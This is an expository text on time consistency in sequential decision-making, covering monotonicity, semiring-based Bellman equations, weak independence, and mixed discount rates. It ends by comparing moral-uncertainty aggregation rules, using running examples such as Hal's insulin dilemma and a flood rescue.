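A ranking can fail partway through a plan even without changing credences like Hal's. Hal also abandoned plans he had ranked first when he used thresholds, caps or justified regret, though his values stayed the same, but not when he used weighted sums or strict priority. The difference depends on whether a planner can find the best policy by working backwards from the last decision. If so, the agent has no reason to change course, because each later choice was already the best one from that point. This method works for an average total, but worth can also be a yes or no, a list or a degree of surprise, so we need conditions that don't depend on numbers.

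### When a better ending makes a plan worse

Suppose a rescue team has an even chance of reaching a flooded village, where it can use a boat that saves four people or one that saves five. Someone who dislikes uncertainty scores each plan by the average number of people saved minus the variance, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around the average. Planning to save four gives an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2. Planning to save five gives an average of 2.5 and a variance of 6.25, so it scores −3.75 and ranks second. But if the team reaches the village, no uncertainty remains, the scores become 4 and 5, and the team should save five.

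The team could keep to its original plan, but then a fifth person would die to reduce an uncertainty that no longer exists. The fault lies in the rule, under which a better ending makes the whole plan worse. A condition called monotonicity excludes this. Write *f*(*s*, *a*, *v*) for the worth of taking action *a* in state *s* when *v* is the worth of what follows in each possible next state. Monotonicity requires that

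if *v* is at least as good as *v*′ in every next state, then *f*(*s*, *a*, *v*) is at least as good as *f*(*s*, *a*, *v*′).

The condition uses only the comparison "at least as good as", so it makes sense even if worth isn't a number. L. G. Mitten used this idea in 1974 to plan without rewards, starting from a preference order over the ways of continuing from each state. Matthew Sobel extended the approach in 1975 to problems with no fixed end. Researchers call these models ordinal dynamic programmes.

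A rule can allow worth to be calculated backwards without being monotonic. The rescue team can calculate its score backwards if it keeps two figures, the average number saved and the average of the squared number. For the plan to save four, these are 4 and 16 at the village and 2 and 8 at the start, so the variance at the start is 8 − 2² = 4. The calculation is correct, but the ranking still reverses. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) derives backward equations for several alternatives to the usual sum of rewards, including the Sharpe ratio, which divides an average return by its spread. Such an equation doesn't by itself guarantee that the best continuation is part of the best plan, as the rescue example shows.

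Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, separate the two requirements. They give three conditions for calculating worth backwards:

- The agent's description of its situation includes everything that affects the probabilities of what happens next.
- The worth of a history combines the worth of its first step with the worth of the rest.
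- The way of summarising uncertain outcomes fits both. Summarising in two stages gives the same result as summarising all at once, and the agent can set aside a known gain and add it back afterwards.

If the summary and the way of combining steps are also monotonic, choosing the best act at each step produces the best policy, provided one exists.

These conditions still allow some aversion to risk. Suppose we score a plan by −ln(average of *e*^(−*n*)), where *n* is the number of people saved. At the start, the plan to save four then scores 0.675 and the plan to save five scores 0.686, so the order is the same before and after the journey. This formula belongs to the exponential family, which Rosas and colleagues single out. Among rules that transform the total, average it and then undo the transformation, only this family lets the agent ignore what it has already gained when gains add up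 over time.

With other transformations, the agent has to remember more. If the value of saving lives levels off, for example, the agent needs to know how many people it has already saved to decide how much risk to take to save the next one. Adding this total to the state makes the backward calculation work again. Adding the agent's whole history to the state always satisfies the first condition, because the history includes everything the probabilities depend on.

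### Other kinds of arithmetic

The backward calculation normally adds and multiplies probabilities, but it can use other operations instead. *Algebraic Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Spanjaard and Weng, 2005) expresses rewards in one semiring and uncertainty in another. A semiring is an algebraic structure with an operation ⊕ in place of addition and ⊗ in place of multiplication. For uncertainty, ⊕ combines alternative events and ⊗ combines successive ones. *Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility* (Weng, 2012) lists several examples.

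| Measure of uncertainty | ⊕ | ⊗ | Impossible | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Add | Multiply | 0 | 1 |
| Possibility, as a number | Take the larger | Multiply | 0 | 1 |
| Possibility, as a grade | Take the higher | Take the lower | Lowest grade | Highest grade |
| Degree of surprise | Take the smaller | Add | ∞ | 0 |

Suppose Hal has no probabilities and knows only that it would be unsurprising to die during an hour without insulin (degree 0) and somewhat surprising to survive it (degree 1). If he waits twice, surviving both hours has degree 1 + 1 = 2, and dying in the second hour has degree 1 + 0 = 1. Dying at some point has degree 0, the smaller of the degrees for dying in the first hour (0) and in the second (1), so it would not be surprising.

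The operations must obey four laws:

- The order and grouping of alternatives make no difference, and including an impossible alternative changes nothing.
- The grouping of successive events makes no difference, and including a certain event changes nothing.
- An impossible event followed by anything else is still impossible.
- ⊗ distributes over ⊕, so (*x* ⊕ *y*) ⊗ *z* = (*x* ⊗ *z*) ⊕ (*y* ⊗ *z*), and the same holds with *z* on the left.

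The distributive law lets a planner work backwards. If Hal survives the first hour, he will either die in the second or live. With probabilities, 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 equals 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.4), so the planner can combine the second hour's outcomes first, then multiply by the first hour's probability once. Degrees of surprise work the same way, since the smaller of 1 + 0 and 1 + 1 equals 1 plus the smaller of 0 and 1. Perny and colleagues use these structures to obtain algebraic versions of Bellman's equations for problems with a finite horizon, whether preferences are complete or partial.

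Weng shows that the distributive law also gives a weak form of independence, under which replacing part of a prospect with something better can't make the whole worse, though it may not make it better. If Hal's death in the first hour has the highest grade of possibility, so does his death overall, whatever he does in the second hour. A rule that uses only this grade therefore ranks all his plans for the second hour equally at the start, though it may rank some above others once he has survived the first.

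Perny and colleagues evaluate policies by generalized expected utility, a criterion developed by Francis Chu and Joseph Halpern. *Great Expectations. Part I* defines it by replacing addition, multiplication and probability in the usual expected utility formula with ⊕, ⊗ and a measure of plausibility. This definition is too broad to guarantee anything about sequences of decisions. According to *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011), Chu and Halpern designed the criterion for single decisions, and sequences need further axioms. Under one of these axioms, an outcome with plausibility *p*₂ in a lottery that itself has plausibility *p*₁ counts as an outcome with plausibility *p*₁ ⊗ *p*₂.

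In an example from *Great Expectations*, an agent doesn't know which of two sets of probabilities is right and ranks each option by the worse of its two expected values, so a continuation worth 1 on the first set and 5 on the second ranks below one worth 2 on both. If both continuations follow a step worth 4 on the first set and 0 on the second, the totals become (5, 5) and (6, 2), and the order reverses. This rule can therefore fail over time for the same reason as the rescue team's.

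### Worth that is only partly ordered

Stachurski and Sargent (2025), in *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets*, allow worth to be anything with a partial order, including a probability distribution over possible totals, without assuming any arithmetic. They represent each policy σ by an operator *T*_σ. If *v* is the worth of what follows from each state, *T*_σ*v* is the worth of following σ for one step and then receiving *v*. The main assumption is monotonicity, which means that a better *v* never gives a worse *T*_σ*v*. The worth of following σ throughout is the *v* that satisfies *T*_σ*v* = *v*, since following σ for one more step then leaves *v* unchanged.

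A policy is "greedy" for *v* if its first step gives a result at least as good as any other policy's when *v* is the worth of what follows. Suppose there are finitely many policies, every *v* has a greedy policy, and the operators meet a stability condition. Stachurski and Sargent prove that a best policy then exists and Bellman's principle holds. The best policies are exactly those greedy for the best achievable worth.

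The theorem requires a greedy policy, which may not exist when moral considerations conflict. If Hal survives the first hour, neither stealing nor waiting again dominates the other, so no policy is greedy and the theorem doesn't apply. A partial order on worth is enough for planning only if the options that matter are comparable. In *Dynamic Programming in Ordered Vector Space*, Stachurski and Peng (2025) also say that the general conditions are difficult to check in practice, and they provide easier tests for worth that we can add and scale as well as rank.

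### A complete ranking with no best policy

Completeness alone doesn't solve the problem. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) studies agents that learn from people's preferences instead of rewards. It starts from a single ranking of prospects over complete histories, whereas Mitten needed a separate preference order for each state. In the paper, a policy is optimal if it is at least as good as every other policy from every history that can occur.

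Their counterexample has an agent that acts twice and each time chooses whether to press a button. After each act, a lamp shows green or red with equal probability. The ranking scores a prospect in one of two ways:

- If it is certain that the agent didn't press the first time and the lamp then showed green, the score is the expected number of presses.
- Otherwise, the score is minus the expected number of presses.

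Every prospect gets a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. At the start, the first case can't apply, because the lamp might show red. Never pressing scores 0, while planning to press only if the lamp first shows green scores −0.5, so the best plan is never to press. But if the agent doesn't press and the lamp shows green, the first case applies. Pressing now scores 1 and not pressing scores 0, so no policy can be best both at the start and at this point.

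The example is artificial, but Hal's cap on the probability of theft also gives a complete ranking and fails in the same way.

### Ties are harmless, reversals are not

The missing condition is weak independence, which Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency. If *B* is at least as good as *A*, then a mixture of *B* and *C* must be at least as good as a mixture of *A* and *C* in the same proportions. Mixing can therefore turn a preference for *B* over *A* into a tie, but can't reverse it. Full independence also requires the converse, which rules out such ties.

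They prove that if a ranking is complete, transitive and weakly independent, every problem with a fixed horizon and finitely many actions and observations has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise. The proof works backwards from the horizon, where there is nothing left to choose. Now consider a history *h*, and suppose that a policy π is best from every history with fewer steps left than *h*.

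1. A rival policy's prospect at *h* is a mixture of its prospects after each possible next event. Replace these by π's prospects one at a time. By weak independence, no replacement makes the mixture worse, and by transitivity, the final mixture is at least as good as the first.
2. The rival now differs from π only in what it does at *h*. If it draws lots between several acts, replace each of them by the best one, which again can't make the mixture worse. A best act exists because the ranking is complete and there are finitely many acts.
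3. Let π take this act at *h*. Then no rival does better from *h*, and we can move back another step.

The condition is also hard to give up. Suppose that *B* is better than *A*, but that mixing *A* with *C* is better than mixing *B* with *C* in the same proportion. Suppose also that chance gives the agent either *C* or a choice between *A* and *B*. The agent should plan beforehand to choose *A*, but should choose *B* if given the choice. The yes-or-no ban fails in this way on Hal's way home, where the possible flood is *C*.

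The theorem covers rankings that no reward can represent. Strict priority is one example, since it satisfies full independence but not continuity, as Hausner's theorem allows. A second example applies the Safety First axiom to an event of "unacceptable risk". The score of a prospect is

its average utility, if the event has no chance of happening,

β*e*^*p*, if the event has a probability *p* above zero,

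where β is a negative number lower than any possible utility. Greater risks score lower because β is negative. If law-breaking is the unacceptable event and β is −21, "steal now" scores −21*e*, or about −57.1, "wait, then steal" scores −31.3 and "wait twice" scores −8.4.

Full independence fails because utility counts only among prospects that carry no risk. Suppose Hal again faces a 0.01 chance of having to trespass on his way home, and that he can later phone for help. Planning to phone and planning to wait then both score about −21.2. If the road turns out to be clear, phoning scores −7.5 and waiting −8.4. A plan that includes phoning is best throughout, so the order hasn't reversed. But waiting also tied for first place at the start, so an agent that picked any top-ranked plan then could regret it later. The agent has to work backwards to find a plan that remains top-ranked.

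If the road floods, every continuation scores −57.1, so later breaches don't affect the ranking, just as they don't under the yes-or-no ban. The theorem guarantees a best policy even if the ranking isn't morally sensible.

An agent with limited memory can follow an optimal policy only if, whenever it can't tell some histories apart, the same act is best in all of them. Several of the repairs to Hal's rankings therefore worked only if he remembered a past trespass, an unused allowance or an option he had turned down.

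### Considerations that discount the future differently

The theorem of Colaço Carr and colleagues assumes that the agent uses the same ranking of histories at every point. An agent that discounts the future may change its ranking over time, even if it simply adds up its considerations. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) illustrates this with a person who values work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and loses half its value for each day of delay, while a day of work is worth 0.3 and loses a tenth.

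| | Value of play tomorrow | Value of work tomorrow | Choice for tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged today | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | Work |
| Judged tomorrow | 0.5 | 0.3 | Play |

Today the person plays, since play is worth more at once, and plans to work from tomorrow. Judged from today, playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, working from the start is worth 3.00, and playing forever is worth 1.00. But each day the same reasoning favours one more day of play, so the person ends up playing forever, the worst of the three plans. A government that discounts money faster than lives could postpone repairs to a dam in the same way, always planning to start next year.

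Such mixtures aren't unusual. *Markov decision models with weighted discounted criteria* (1994) mentions investment, production and projects of different durations as situations that lead to sums with several discount rates.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose that each consideration and the overall ranking satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and that the overall ranking is indifferent between two prospects whenever every consideration is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the overall worth must then be a weighted sum, say *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂. Put one more step in front, and the later prospects count as

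*w*₁γ₁*V*₁ + *w*₂γ₂*V*₂,

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the two discount factors. For today's ranking of tomorrow's options to match tomorrow's, the two sums must give the weights in the same ratio. If both considerations count and can vary freely, this requires γ₁ = γ₂. No fixed weights can satisfy all the conditions when the rates differ.

One repair is to let the weights depend on the past. If the weights on play and work both start at 1, they become 0.5 and 0.9 after a day. Tomorrow's comparison is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for play against 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for work, just as it looked today, so the person works as planned. The agent stores only one extra number for each consideration.

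The drawback is that the first day's point of view governs every later day. After ten days, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.3 per cent of the weight on work. Pitis thinks this gives one moment too much power, particularly when the "days" are generations, because people shouldn't be stuck with their ancestors' preferences. As a compromise, the agent can let the weights drift back towards fresh ones. If the drift is slow enough, the person still plays once and then works. This makes the agent slightly less consistent, but the result is almost as good by the first day's standards. By those standards, playing once and then working for 30 days is already better than always working, whatever happens afterwards.

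### The seven proposals compared

We compare the basic version of each proposal on five tests. In these versions, strict priority has no slack, the ban uses a yes-or-no record and ranks welfare second, and the agent applies the same cap at each decision. The dominance rule uses expected values. Justified regret gives the moral theories equal rank. The voting rule is variance voting, and the weighted sum uses one discount rate.

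This case shows why only the weighted sum is continuous. Let *A* save ten people lawfully, *B* save five people lawfully, and *C* save nobody and break the law. Every proposal ranks *A* above *B* and *B* above *C*, so continuity requires some gamble between *A* and *C* to be exactly as good as *B*. If each life counts 1 and a breach counts −5, a two-thirds chance of *A* and a one-third chance of *C* is as good as *B*, since 10 × 2/3 − 5 × 1/3 = 5.

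The other rules have no such gamble, as is already clear for those that put the law first. If welfare comes first, an even gamble ties with *B* on lives but does worse on the law. With a cap of 0.4, a gamble is either over the cap or saves at least six people on average. The dominance rule requires a gamble to equal *B* on both considerations, and none does. Under justified regret, *B* scores 0 until the gamble's average passes five people, and then 1, which is higher than the gamble's score. In a vote between two policies, the theory with the higher credence decides, and the other theory breaks any tie.

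| Proposal | Complete | Independent | Continuous | Consistent over time | Unaffected by extra options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict priority | Yes | Yes | No: lower considerations can't make up for a higher one | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute ban | Yes | No: a shared remote risk can reverse the order | No: any chance of a breach is too much | No: the ban applies again once the remote risk has passed | Yes |
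| Cap on risk | Yes | No: a lottery can beat both plans it mixes | No: the ranking jumps at the cap | No: a possible theft becomes a certain one | Yes |
| Dominance | No: most conflicts stay unranked | Yes | No: gambles rarely match a plan on every consideration | Partly: an undominated plan stays undominated, but the agent may switch to a worse one | Yes |
| Justified regret | Yes | No: adding the same early death to both plans can reverse them | No: scores jump when one average overtakes another | No: past risks that no plan affected stop counting | No: an option nobody would choose can create regret |
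| Voting | Not always: the votes and the policy can keep changing each other | No: decisions in other branches change the strength of the votes | No: the theory with the higher credence decides | No: recalculating midway changes the strength of the votes | No: a disastrous option can weaken a theory's other votes |

Each rule that fails independence also fails over time. The proof leads us to expect this because the failures are reversals, not just ties. Variants of the rules can give different results. The cap would pass the time test if Hal carried his unused allowance forward, and adding slack to strict priority would make it fail the last two tests.

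Justified regret and voting also fail because they produce a new ranking for each set of options, whereas the theorem of Colaço Carr and colleagues starts with a ranking of prospects that exists before anyone knows which are available. The regret score can even change when someone lists the same theory twice.

Voting also shows how this dependence on the options can keep a ranking from holding over time. Suppose Hal has a credence of 0.52 in the welfare theory and 0.48 in the legal theory, and he will decide twice whether to steal. Stealing would gain 3.4 units of welfare the first time and 1 unit the second. Because the first decision raises the average spread of the welfare scores, the welfare theory's vote in the second decision is only about 0.21, against 0.48 for the legal theory, so Hal plans to obey the law in that decision. After the first decision, he recalculates with only the second.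 The welfare theory wins by 0.52 to 0.48, and he steals.
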